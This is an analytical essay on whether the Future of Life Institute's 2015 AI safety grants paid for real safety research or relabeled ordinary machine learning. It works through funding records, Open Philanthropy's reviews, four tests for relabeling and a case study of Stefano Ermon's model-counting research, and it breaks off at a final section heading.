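# Did the 2015 Future of Life Institute grants fund AI safety research or relabel ordinary machine learning?

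## The 2015 grant round and what it asked for

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, announced about $7 million in grants to 37 research teams for work on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) "robust and beneficial". The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, provided the money. Some recipients already worked on the dangers of AI far more powerful than anything that existed in 2015, while others were university researchers whose projects dealt with self-driving cars, trading algorithms or legal liability.

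AI safety research, broadly defined, aims to prevent AI systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. People disagree about how much of it the 2015 round paid for. Critics say many of the projects were research that the same people would have done anyway, with the same questions and methods, relabeled as safety. Defenders answer that the round made the subject respectable among academics and drew new people to it. The dispute starts from the broad terms on which FLI offered the money.

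### From Puerto Rico to Musk's $10 million

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Skype founder Jaan Tallinn helped to pay for the meeting. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the press out and promised that nobody's remarks would circulate without permission. The scientific committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, research directors from Google and Microsoft, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Most sessions dealt with jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. One session, whose speakers included Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, covered the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI system might improve itself rapidly and repeatedly. At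 least eleven people in the group photograph went on to lead projects that FLI funded six months later.

The meeting produced an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter recommended more research on making AI systems do "what we want them to do" and said that researchers could pursue concrete directions immediately. It does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, which helps explain why people with such different views signed it. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, leading figures in mainstream machine learning, signed alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligent machines. Thousands of others signed within the year.

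Musk announced his $10 million donation on 15 January. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his statement that "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The phrase "AI safety" was Musk's, whereas the researchers had put their names to "robust and beneficial". Much of the later argument about the grants concerns the difference between those two descriptions.

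With the letter went a longer document that sketched the research in question. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide the field into a short-term and a long-term agenda. (Daniel Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was FLI's president.) The short-term agenda covers economics, law, ethics and computer science. Under computer science it has four headings:

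- verification, or how to prove that a system has certain formally stated properties;
- validity, or how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted effects;
- security, or how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating a system;
- control, or how to keep meaningful human control over a system once it is running.

The long-term agenda repeats the same four headings for much more capable machines. Verification extends to systems that rewrite themselves, and control extends to systems that might have reasons to resist being switched off. An academic working on verification in 2015 could therefore find their field named in both halves of the document, though the problems were quite different.

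### Machine learning, training and guarantees

In machine learning, a person supplies examples, such as thousands of street photographs marked "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", rather than writing out the rules as an ordinary programmer would. A procedure called training then adjusts numbers inside a program until the program's answers fit the examples. The resulting program is called a model, and often nobody can work out what rule it follows.

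Engineers usually test a model by counting its mistakes on examples it wasn't trained on. The count is a fair guide as long as later cases resemble those examples. If a self-driving car's model has been trained and tested only on photographs of sunny streets, it may go badly wrong in snow, and it may give its wrong answers with high confidence. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use.

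A formal guarantee rests on proof instead of counting. In the general form that Russell and colleagues give, a system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ if its environment satisfies assumptions φ. Proving such a statement is called formal verification. Their example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that manages a computer's hardware. Its developers checked it mathematically against a precise description of what it should do, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

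A system can be dangerous even if a proof of this kind is correct, because the assumption φ may be false in the real world or the requirement ψ may poorly state what people wanted. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt. No proof can rule out this problem, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

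For models that learn, the usual guarantee is statistical. In its simplest form it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error rate is no more than ε, where δ and ε are small numbers that the researcher picks:

P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Russell and colleagues point out that such results mostly assume independent examples drawn from one unchanging source, an assumption that distribution shift violates. They add that even when the assumption holds, a useful guarantee may need an impractically large number of examples. Computer scientists had been working on these problems for years before 2015, so a researcher could take them up out of concern about future AI or for older reasons.

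### The terms of the call

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its call for proposals on 22 January 2015 (Kumar 2016, *Grants Timeline*). *Grants RFP Overview* (FLI 2015) required research to aim at making AI "more robust and/or beneficial", as opposed to the field's standard goal of making it more capable. As a rule of thumb, any project with that focus was eligible, even if the call did not list its topic.

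Dewey, who oversaw the grants for FLI, explained the distinction to Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, by comparing AI research to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and a safety engineer makes sure it does not blow up. These jobs are separate in a power plant but often coincide in machine learning. A vision system that still recognises pedestrians in snow, for example, is both safer and a better product. The call contained no method for telling robustness from capability in such cases, so applicants and reviewers had to decide for themselves.

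FLI said it would give priority to research aimed at keeping AI robust and beneficial even if it came to greatly exceed current abilities. A project could earn that priority either by addressing advanced future AI directly or by solving near-term problems whose solutions were "likely to be important first steps" towards long-term ones. The second criterion was broad, because in 2015 nobody could say with much confidence which near-term results would turn out to be first steps.

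Two of the winning proposals, both well within the call's scope, show the range of projects funded. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes Seth Baum's summary of his proposal to map the steps by which people might build artificial superintelligence. He planned to use fault trees, a standard risk-analysis tool that traces how combinations of events lead to a failure. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan proposed to study how trading algorithms, which already dominated large parts of the financial markets, could destabilise them.

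The 2015 grant round invited ordinary computer science. FLI's list of example topics began with verification, validity, security and control, defined in the same words as in the priorities document, and FLI expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science. A specialist in formal verification who proposed a formal verification project was doing what FLI had asked for, so if relabeling took place, the applicants need not have deceived anyone.

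The passage that matters most to the critics is about other funders. FLI meant the money "to complement, not supplement, conventional funding". It wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone because it was long-term, non-commercial, speculative or outside the mainstream. According to the call, a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research; for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency; or for corporate laboratories.

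The wording was looser than that, however. FLI conceded "inevitable overlaps" in the same sentence, and the eligibility rule that followed concerned only the aim of the research, not whether the applicant could get money elsewhere. FLI wanted work that DARPA would generally not fund, but in the priorities document Russell and colleagues cited HACMS, a DARPA programme for building high-assurance software, as an example of recent progress in verification, and they named another DARPA project under security.

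FLI did collect the information needed to judge such cases. Each full proposal had to include a short statement of how the project fitted into the applicant's present research and a list of all current and pending financial support for the senior staff. American funding agencies ask for much the same information. A close fit suggests that the team can do the work, but also that it might have done the work without the grant. FLI asked reviewers to consider the team's qualifications on the topic and the feasibility of the plan, which favours established lines of work, but also the chance of opening new lines of inquiry. In its instructions for the first stage, FLI wrote that it wanted to encourage researchers to enter relevant areas new to them, and that they needed no earlier publications in those areas.

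FLI published summaries and technical abstracts of the winning projects, but not the statements of fit or the lists of other funding. To find out whether a project continued earlier work, readers have to compare its abstract with what the researcher published before and after the grant.

### Selection and money

Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, a large response for an unusual topic and a deadline of about five weeks. FLI's reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May, and a panel ranked these in late June. The 37 awards went to about one applicant in eight, or about half of those invited.

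*AI risk*, a set of slides by FLI co-founder Victoria Krakovna, lists 32 project grants, one centre grant and four outreach grants. The centre grant provided $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre under Bostrom to study long-term AI policy. The outreach grants came to about $450,000 and paid for expert workshops, a one-day summit on AI and employment, a reasoning course for AI students and a summer programme for gifted school pupils. The charge of relabeling is aimed at the 32 project grants, which shared the remaining $5 million or so, an average of about $160,000 each.

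Sources disagree about the total because they count different things. The "$11M" in the heading of FLI's July announcement covers the whole programme, including about $7 million for the 37 teams and $4 million that FLI held back for later. Of the $7 million, $6 million came from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Press reports did not keep these sums separate. Vanian described the $7 million as part of Musk's $10 million, and the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* assigns the entire $10 million to the 37 projects. In a second, smaller round in 2018, FLI gave out $2 million, which also came from Musk's original pledge (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*).

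The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later summary, gives the figure of $6.5 million but still counts 37 recipients. FLI does not explain the difference. The July amounts were recommendations, and FLI checked the grants between July and September, so some sums may have fallen in that time, though this is a guess.

### Open Philanthropy's view of the round

Open Philanthropy explained its contribution to the grant round in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published that August. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser, and they concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. FLI also had to pay out Musk's donation evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so any one-year or two-year project would have left part of the budget unspent. Open Philanthropy's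 contribution removed that obstacle and covered all the proposals that the panel had ranked as strongest.

Open Philanthropy thought it "fairly likely" that some of the successful projects would otherwise have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that most would have. This was not a major concern for it, because it also wanted the grants to build the field by attracting people and respectability to AI safety. It saw the round as the first set of grants openly directed at mainstream academic work on the subject, and it wanted good applicants to come away willing to stay in the area. A grant could therefore be worth making even if the research would have gone ahead without it. Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in 2017.

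In the 2015 account, Open Philanthropy was defending its own grant. FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication, and its authors disclosed friendships and former working ties with several applicants and with Dewey. The account's criticisms are therefore stronger evidence than its praise. For instance, Open Philanthropy found fewer first-rate proposals than FLI's early estimate had led it to expect.

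Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they could not tell which kinds of research were eligible. Others were unsure how to handle FLI's 15% cap on overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its running costs. The most serious problem was the size of the budgets. FLI told finalists by email that it expected "a much higher success rate" for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and another significant increase at $100,000. Open Philanthropy summarised this as advice to stay below $100,000, and thought that small budgets and long proposals had made applying less worthwhile.

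The pressure on budgets bears on relabeling, though Open Philanthropy did not spell out how. A grant of $100,000 over three years comes to about $33,000 a year. An established group can far more easily use that to extend existing work than to start on an unfamiliar problem, so FLI's advice probably favoured research that was already under way.

Several proposals from leading institutions that Open Philanthropy considered strong were withdrawn between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that the budget advice had contributed. It also suspected that the withdrawals might partly explain why the funded projects included rather little deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks that was then transforming the field. It never had the chance to ask the applicants why they withdrew.

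## The charge of relabeling and how to test it

A critic of the 2015 round might describe relabeling as follows. A university group already has students, software and a list of next steps in some branch of machine learning. When a funder offers money for AI safety, the group's leader proposes those same next steps and adds an opening page about self-driving cars or superintelligent machines. The resulting papers are sound, but the group would have written them anyway with money from another funder. The funder counts them as progress in AI safety, so the field looks larger than it is, while the problems that worried the funder get no more attention than before.

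The Future of Life Institute (FLI) anticipated that applicants might relabel their existing work. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) includes a question from an imaginary applicant with a "relatively mainstream AI research program" who wonders about repackaging it for the competition. FLI answered that it was very sensitive to "fishing for money" and would neither fund such proposals nor renew any it had funded by mistake. The page is dated December 2015, but its instructions give 1 March as the coming deadline, so FLI must have written it while applicants were still preparing their proposals.

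The threat about renewal had some force, because grantees had to report every year and FLI expected its review committee to end some grants, cut others and offer a few more money. But the committee's task was to check that the research was making progress and still matched the spirit of the original proposal. A project that consisted of old work from the start and delivered what its leader promised would meet both conditions. Annual reports were a better safeguard against grantees who promised something new and then drifted back to their usual research.

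FLI's answer also left open what counted as fishing. FLI objected to presenting an existing programme as if it fit the theme, but some existing programmes, such as those in verification, did fit. A grantee's field alone therefore doesn't show whether the grantee relabeled anything.

### Who has made the charge in print

The strongest published source is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), which reviewed the round about halfway through the three-year projects. One of the lessons it listed was a growing concern about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the applicants in practice continue research they had already planned. It contrasted these with attempts to find or solve open problems in controlling AI systems or making them reliable.

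This is a mild worry ("somewhat more concerned") about a possibility. Open Philanthropy did not accuse any grantee or estimate how many projects fitted the description. But it listed the remark among the matters on which it had changed its mind since making the grant, and the whole review was about the 2015 round, so some of the 37 projects probably prompted it. The concern went further than the one it had expressed in 2015, when it expected some of the winners to have other possible sources of money. By 2017 it was also worried about what the researchers were doing.

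In 2015 Open Philanthropy picked out several research directions as particularly promising, though with low confidence. They included robustness to changes of context, and calibration of uncertainty, which means getting a system's stated confidence to match how often it is right. Statisticians and machine learning researchers had already studied both for years, so Open Philanthropy cannot have meant in its 2017 complaint that all work on a standard topic is relabeling. Within a subject like calibration, the complaint applies only to researchers who don't take up an open safety problem.

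Apart from this review, little criticism of the 2015 round seems to have been published. No named author appears to have published a critique that goes through the projects one by one. Remarks on internet forums are sometimes dismissive, but they are too brief to test. Someone could also think that most of the grants produced nothing useful and still favour making them, on the ground that a grant competition can lead engineers to problems that nobody worried about AI has thought of.

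The people best placed to criticise the round had reasons not to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had argued for years that ordinary computer science neglected the dangers of very capable AI. But a MIRI researcher, Benja Fallenstein, received one of the grants, which may have discouraged public complaints, or MIRI's staff may simply have been glad that a large funder had taken an interest in the subject.

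People who work on AI risk have complained more generally about academic funding, mostly in connection with later programmes. They argue that conferences, journals and PhD supervisors reward work that fits an existing subfield, and the hardest problems about advanced AI do not yet have one. A professor who needs money for students therefore has an incentive to promise exploratory research and then supervise ordinary work. This incentive could lead to relabeling in any grant programme, but it is not evidence about what the 2015 grantees did.

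### Open Philanthropy's tally

Open Philanthropy sorted most of the 37 grants into groups and, for some groups, judged whether the work would have happened without the grants.

| Group | Grants | Would the work have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Especially likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgement given |
| Others promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
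| Policy and strategy projects | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
| The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and its summer programme SPARC | 2 | No judgement given |
| Left undescribed | 8 | No judgement given |

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them were concerned about AI before 2015. CFAR, which teaches reasoning skills, received two of FLI's four outreach grants, and Open Philanthropy later supported both CFAR and SPARC directly.

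The figure of eight in the table's last row comes from subtraction and is correct only if no grant falls into two groups. Some overlap would not be surprising, since effective altruists also work on AI policy and CFAR has close ties to the movement. If the eight effective-altruist grants included all six policy projects and both CFAR grants, sixteen grants would be left undescribed.

Open Philanthropy gave no reason to think that the grants it left undescribed were relabeled machine learning. It may have found them middling, or too far from its own expertise to judge. It also said it mostly avoided naming projects because its impressions were rough and could unfairly damage reputations, and the same caution may have kept it from describing a group of weak projects at all.

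The charge of relabeling concerns academics in computer science and ethics, whereas Open Philanthropy's doubts were about policy projects and effective altruists. The grant may have made little difference to an effective altruist who had studied AI risk for years and would have continued without FLI's money, but that person was not relabeling anything, because the research had always been about safety.

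Open Philanthropy thought that nine promising projects, about a quarter of the grants, were unlikely to have happened without the round. This is evidence against the charge of relabeling. Since Open Philanthropy listed policy and effective altruism separately, most of the nine were probably academic projects. But it had not evaluated the projects in depth, and it had low confidence in these judgements and in those about policy, which weakens the evidence.

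The review also assesses about eight projects that were "below the bar" for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, and that may have received funding only because of its money. The review does not match these projects to rows of the table. Based on their first-year reports, it concludes that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The grantees wrote those reports themselves, for a funder that could decline to renew their grants. The reports are evidence that the grantees were productive, but a group can also be very productive while continuing its earlier research.

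Open Philanthropy was also not a disinterested judge. It was assessing its own grant, and FLI's staff read the text before publication. The opinion that four of the projects were especially good for the field came from Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for risks from advanced AI. That gave him reasons to think well of the selection, but he also knew far more about the proposals than an outsider could. His involvement is therefore a reason to discount the praise somewhat rather than to ignore the whole tally.

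### What $60,000 a year could pay for

Open Philanthropy was somewhat surprised at how little some of the projects cost. Many ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, which it thought was less than the cost of a single graduate student.

The comparison matters because students do much of the daily work in a university computer science group, so a grant that does not cover one student cannot set up a new team. The university, a government agency or a company has to pay the rest. The student will usually rely on data, software and methods that this other money has already paid for, which keeps the research close to the group's earlier work.

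Small sums also make it hard to tell what a grant caused. Suppose a professor already has enough government money for two students when FLI offers her most of the cost of one. She could use FLI's grant for a student she was already paying and spend the savings on a new student with an unrelated project. The paper crediting FLI would have appeared anyway, and the grant's actual effect would be the unrelated project. Nobody could detect this from the paper, and the professor herself might not see it that way.

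The budgets may also have affected who applied. A full proposal could run to fifteen pages, and writing one is much easier for a researcher who has already planned the work. A modest grant is therefore more attractive to someone with an established programme than to someone who would first have to learn a new subject. Open Philanthropy suspected in 2015 that the small budgets had helped drive away some strong applicants from leading institutions, and with them some work on deep learning. It did not say whether those applicants were new to safety.

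The low figure also has innocent explanations. A philosopher or a lawyer needs no laboratory and may need no students. FLI had decided to lower the average grant so that it could fund more projects, and some applicants complained about this to Open Philanthropy's advisers.

Open Philanthropy may have contributed to the figure that surprised it. Musk's donation had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, so Open Philanthropy looked for applicants with one-year and two-year plans who could take their money over a longer period. Many of those it approached agreed. For example, a two-year project at $90,000 a year would become a three-year project at $60,000 a year for the same total. Open Philanthropy planned to look further into the costs. Until someone does, the figure is best read as a sign that many grants were too small to redirect a research group, though a grant of that size could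 still redirect one person in the group.

### Four tests

Relabeling has two parts, since the research must be unchanged and it must have been going to happen anyway. Neither part says anything about whether the research was useful, which is a separate reason to care about the grants. Four tests cover these points:

- Continuity test: did the project carry on the grantee's earlier line of work unchanged?
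- Funding test: would the grantee probably have done the work without this grant?
- Problem-choice test: did the safety aim change which question the grantee studied, or what counted as an answer?
- Use test: did later AI safety researchers build on the result?

A project passes the continuity and funding tests if the answer is no, and the problem-choice and use tests if the answer is yes.

The tests can give different results for the same project, as an invented example shows. A professor has spent ten years on programs that forecast river floods, and she specializes in making them report how uncertain they are. In 2015 she proposes the next improvement to her method, adds a page on the dangers of overconfident AI and wins a grant. The project fails the continuity test because it uses the mathematics and data of her earlier papers, and it fails the problem-choice test because she would have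 picked the same question if she had never heard of AI safety. However, her government grant has just run out and no other funder wants the work, so she would have stopped without FLI's money. The project therefore passes the funding test and, by the definition used here, is not relabeling.

Now suppose the government had renewed her grant. She would have written the same papers, but the project would fail the funding test too, making it a clear case of relabeling. Someone who had only the papers could not tell the two situations apart.

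Suppose instead that the safety aim had made her stricter. She used to judge a forecasting method by its average error over all floods. Now she rejects any method that lacks a guarantee for the worst flood in a century, including some she would once have published. She still studies rivers and uses her old data, so someone who read only the titles of her papers would notice no change. The project passes the problem-choice test, and the continuity test becomes a matter of degree.

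The continuity test is the easiest of the four to apply, because anyone can compare a researcher's publications before and after 2015. It is also the easiest to over-interpret. Experts bring their existing tools to new problems, and FLI wanted applicants with qualifications in their topic, so we should expect a good deal of continuity even in the best projects. A change of direction can also mislead, because many researchers changed direction in these years because deep learning was succeeding, and a grantee who did the same might have had reasons unrelated to safety.

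The problem-choice test requires a closer reading. The introduction to a paper is of little use, since a relabeled project would mention safety there. The evidence is in the technical sections, in what the researchers assume about the world, what they measure or prove, and which results they treat as failures. If someone could delete every reference to safety without changing a theorem or an experiment, the safety aim probably had little influence on the work. This is not conclusive, because a researcher may choose a problem for the sake of safety and then describe it in neutral terms for a conference whose reviewers don't share the concern.

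Direct evidence for the funding test is rare. Papers usually name their funders, and if one lists the NSF or DARPA alongside FLI, a conventional funder was willing to pay for some of the work. That counts somewhat against the project, since FLI wanted to complement such funders, but it does not show that they would have paid for all of it. Earlier grants on the same topic are better evidence, and so is a clear commercial use, because a company might then have paid for the research or done it itself.

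A project passes the use test only if later safety researchers adopted its method, its data or its way of stating the problem. The test takes years to apply, and the result depends partly on luck. In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter once AI became advanced enough to be a serious danger. A researcher could sincerely work on a new safety problem and choose an approach that nobody needed later. Citations are a poor measure of use unless someone reads them in context, because researchers often cite a paper as related work without relying on it.

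A relabeled project can also pass the use test. If safety researchers come to depend on the flood professor's method, she was right to say that it mattered for safety. But if she would have developed it without FLI, the grant did not produce it. Critics of relabeling often fail to separate the complaint that the description is false from the complaint that the money made no difference. The problem-choice and use tests mainly assess whether the description was fair, and the funding test mainly assesses whether the money made a difference.

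### What the private files would show

The public evidence on each project starts with the abstract and lay summary that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released from the winning proposal. FLI asked for a 200-word abstract suitable for an academic journal and a summary of up to 200 words explaining the significance of the work to laypeople. The full proposals, including the statements of fit and the lists of other funding, have stayed private. Applicants had a strong incentive to stress safety in the lay summary, so the most accessible text about a project is also where relabeling would be most likely. The abstract is a useful check because a summary about superintelligence sometimes accompanies an abstract about a familiar technical problem.

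The rejected applications are private as well. Open Philanthropy said in 2015 that it could not share them, so outsiders can't tell how often the reviewers rejected a proposal for relabeling. If they did so often, relabeling would be less common among the winners than among the applicants. It is equally possible that they seldom noticed it, or noticed it and did not mind.

The losing applicants would also provide the best available evidence for the funding test. If most of them did the research they had proposed anyway, the winners would probably have done theirs without a grant too. The fairest comparison is between projects just above and just below the cut-off, since these should be of similar quality.

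Such a comparison could be made on a small scale. Amodei sat on the review panel, and in the first round he argued for eleven proposals, ten of which advanced. Open Philanthropy believed these ten would not have advanced without him. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected four, and it is unclear from Open Philanthropy's notes whether the other two were rejected or withdrawn. Someone who knew the names could compare what the four rejected applicants published over the next three years with the work of the four winners. With so few cases the result would only be suggestive, but it would be better than guessing from the winners alone.

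Even complete files would leave room for judgement. A list of pending applications shows what a researcher had asked other funders for but not what they would have granted, and a statement of fit is the applicant's own description of the project. Open Philanthropy saw all the proposals and the panel's written reports, and in 2015 it thought the projects its money paid for were very unlikely to have received anything from the round otherwise. Two years later it was no longer sure which projects its money had paid for, because FLI might have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller.

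## Probabilistic inference with guarantees: Stefano Ermon's project

Stefano Ermon's project is among the funded projects that look most like relabeling. Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had been publishing on one family of algorithms since 2013, and most of his publications in the grant's first year extended it. The Future of Life Institute's *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (2023) lists his award as $250,000, well above the average for the project grants.

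Ermon's proposal starts with self-driving cars, which have to estimate, for example, the probability that a pedestrian will cross the road. Calculating probabilities from a model is called probabilistic inference. He wrote that exact inference methods could not handle large problems, and that most of the approximate methods that could handle them did not guarantee accuracy, so nobody could rule out "catastrophic failures". He proposed to develop methods that would handle large problems and supply "certificates" of accuracy, as formal verification does.

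In the Future of Life Institute's *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability*, Ermon gives the example of a car whose software computes a 0.01 probability that another car will cut into its lane when the true probability is 0.1. The software may then make a fatal decision.

### Counting by repeated halving

Inference can often be turned into counting. Suppose a model describes a street scene with yes-or-no variables, such as "the light is green" and "the pedestrian crosses", and a logical formula specifies which combinations are possible. If the possible combinations are all equally likely, the probability that the pedestrian crosses is the number in which she crosses divided by the total number. The possible combinations are the formula's solutions, and counting them is called model counting.

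A formula with 1,000 variables has about 10^300 possible combinations of values, far too many to check one by one. Checking a random sample does not help much either. Ermon's slides, *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees*, give the example of a formula with 10^60 solutions among those combinations. A combination picked at random is a solution with probability 10^−240, so a sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none.

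Ermon's alternative resembles a way of counting the people in a hall. Everyone raises a hand and tosses a coin, and those who get tails lower their hands. The rest toss again, and so on until no hands are up. Each round removes about half of the hands, so the number of rounds shows roughly how many people there are. Solutions can't toss coins, but random parity constraints have a similar effect:

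1. Toss a coin for each variable to decide whether it goes into the constraint. Toss once more to decide whether an odd or an even number of the chosen variables must be true.
2. Add the constraint to the formula. Any given solution satisfies it with probability 1/2, so on average half of the solutions survive.
3. Add more constraints in the same way, and use a SAT solver, a program that searches for a single solution to a formula, to check whether any solution is left.
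4. Repeat with fresh constraints, and find the number of constraints at which the solver usually stops finding solutions.

Parity constraints are also called XOR constraints, after the logical operation "exclusive or". If a formula has |S| solutions, the average number that survive m constraints is

|S| / 2^m

If a formula has 1,024 solutions, one constraint leaves about 512, two leave about 256, and ten leave about one. So if the solver usually finds a solution with fewer than ten constraints and usually fails with more, the formula has roughly 2^10 = 1,024 solutions. The solver only has to find one solution at a time, without listing them all. According to Ermon, solvers had progressed in 25 years from problems with 100 variables to problems with a million.

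Real models usually make some combinations more likely than others. In *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality*, Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2013) handled this with an algorithm called WISH, in which the solver looks for the most probable surviving combination rather than just any one. They proved that WISH estimates the total weight of all combinations to within a factor of 16, and that the user can make the probability of error as small as desired. A factor of 16 is loose enough to allow any answer from 64 to 16,384 for 1,024 equally weighted solutions, or an answer of 0.01 when the correct value is 0.1. More computation can narrow the factor as far as the user wants.

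### How short can the constraints be?

If a coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 variables goes into a constraint, the constraint contains about 500 of them. Such constraints slow the solver badly, because it cannot infer anything from one until it has fixed about 499 of its variables. A constraint on three variables is much easier to use but gives a weaker guarantee.

For example, a formula that fixes 990 of its 1,000 variables and leaves ten free has 1,024 solutions. A constraint on three randomly chosen variables includes none of the ten free ones about 97% of the time. When that happens, it either keeps all 1,024 solutions or removes them all. The average number of solutions kept is still correct, but any single run could be far off. A constraint on about 500 variables includes none of the free ones only about once in a thousand times.

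In *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015), Zhao, Chaturapruek and two colleagues, with Ermon as last author, worked out how short the constraints can be. Long constraints include each variable with probability 1/2. The paper proves that, when the number of constraints m grows in proportion to the number of variables n, the smallest probability that still guarantees a good estimate is of the order of (log m)/m. The average length of a constraint can therefore be proportional to log n instead of n/2, but no shorter without losing the guarantee. With fewer constraints relative to the number of variables, each may have to be longer.

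They also derived upper and lower bounds on the count that hold for constraints of any length, so a user can trade accuracy for speed. On one test formula with 576 variables, short constraints gave a good lower bound in about twenty minutes, whereas a rival program with long constraints took thirteen hours to produce its estimate. The upper bounds were often much worse. On a logarithmic scale, the true count for another formula was 27, and short constraints gave a lower bound of 25.3 and an upper bound of 201.5.

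In *Beyond Parity Constraints* (2016), Achim, Sabharwal and Ermon asked whether other random constraints could replace XORs. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into simple oscillating parts, to relate a constraint's statistical quality to how readily its outcome changes when a few variables change. XORs are best by this measure, but a solver can handle some of the alternatives ten or a hundred times faster. The alternatives gave good lower bounds but no useful upper bounds. In the published reviews, an ICML referee called this "a pity", because upper bounds are the hard part.

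The third result concerns variational inference, which replaces a complicated probability distribution with the closest simple one. This is fast, but in earlier methods the error could be arbitrarily large. In *Tight Variational Bounds via Random Projections and I-Projections*, Hsu, Achim and Ermon (2015) added random parity constraints to the complicated distribution before approximating it. They proved that, with high probability, the resulting estimate of the true total weight Z lies between Z/(32(n + 1)) and 4Z, where n is the number of variables. For 1,000 variables, the estimate could still be about 32,000 times too small.

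The theorem assumes that the computer finds the best simple approximation. The program that Hsu and colleagues tested improves its answer step by step and may stop at one that is better only than similar answers. They acknowledge that they cannot certify that its answer is the best. In tests it greatly outperformed the standard variational method, but it does not give users the kind of certificate that Ermon promised in his proposal.

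### The same research before the grant

These papers directly continue Ermon's earlier work. In 2013 he published WISH, which used random parity constraints to guarantee estimates within a factor of 16. Later that year, *Optimization With Parity Constraints* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2013) tried shorter constraints and obtained weaker, one-sided guarantees. *Low-density Parity Constraints for Hashing-Based Discrete Integration* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2014) then proved that constraints could involve fewer than half the variables and keep the full guarantee.

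The 2014 result left open whether even shorter constraints would work. Zhao and colleagues took up that question and adapted their counting procedure from the 2014 algorithm. Ashish Sabharwal co-authored all three of the earlier papers and two from the grant period. The variational paper departed more from the earlier work, though it too improved on a method that Ermon and a student, Michael Zhu, had published in 2015.

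The dates also suggest that some of the research was already under way. Hsu and colleagues released their paper in October 2015, three months after the awards, and Zhao and colleagues released theirs in December. A quick team could have done the work from scratch in that time, but it would have been much easier for a team that already had the question, the algorithm and most of the proof techniques.

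Neither paper mentions safety. Zhao and colleagues tried their method on tables from statistics, including the distribution of finch species across the Galápagos Islands, the marriage rules of the Purum people in India, and defects in a factory's output. Hsu and colleagues used grids from physics and a model of handwritten digits. These are reasonable ways to test an inference algorithm, but neither the problems nor the measures of success depend on a concern about dangerous AI. The project therefore does badly on the continuity and problem-choice tests.

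### Who else was willing to pay

The acknowledgements are more favourable to the project. Zhao and colleagues thank only FLI, so the paper gives no sign that a conventional agency was paying for the same work. However, Ermon and colleagues credit an NSF grant for at least one of its predecessors, their 2013 paper on shorter constraints.

The NSF then supported what appears to be the same programme again. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a $90,000 NSF award to Stanford for the year from September 2016. The entry does not name the investigator, but three of its opening sentences match Ermon's FLI proposal almost word for word, including the one about self-driving cars. The project was to reason under uncertainty with better guarantees of accuracy by using random projections based on hashing, another description of the parity-constraint method.

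The FLI proposal warns of catastrophic failures and promises to improve the safety of autonomous agents. The NSF version leaves these claims out and offers more efficient algorithms for medical diagnosis, computer vision and other applications. If the NSF award was Ermon's, he could describe much the same research without the safety argument to a funder with no particular interest in AI safety.

This doesn't prove that the NSF would have paid for everything. Its award came a year later and was little more than a third the size of FLI's, and results from FLI-funded work may have helped Ermon win it. But FLI had meant to complement funders such as the NSF, and Ermon seems to have been a good candidate for both. He would probably have done much of this work without FLI, perhaps more slowly. By the definition used here, the project's first year was most likely relabeling.

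### Is accuracy a safety property?

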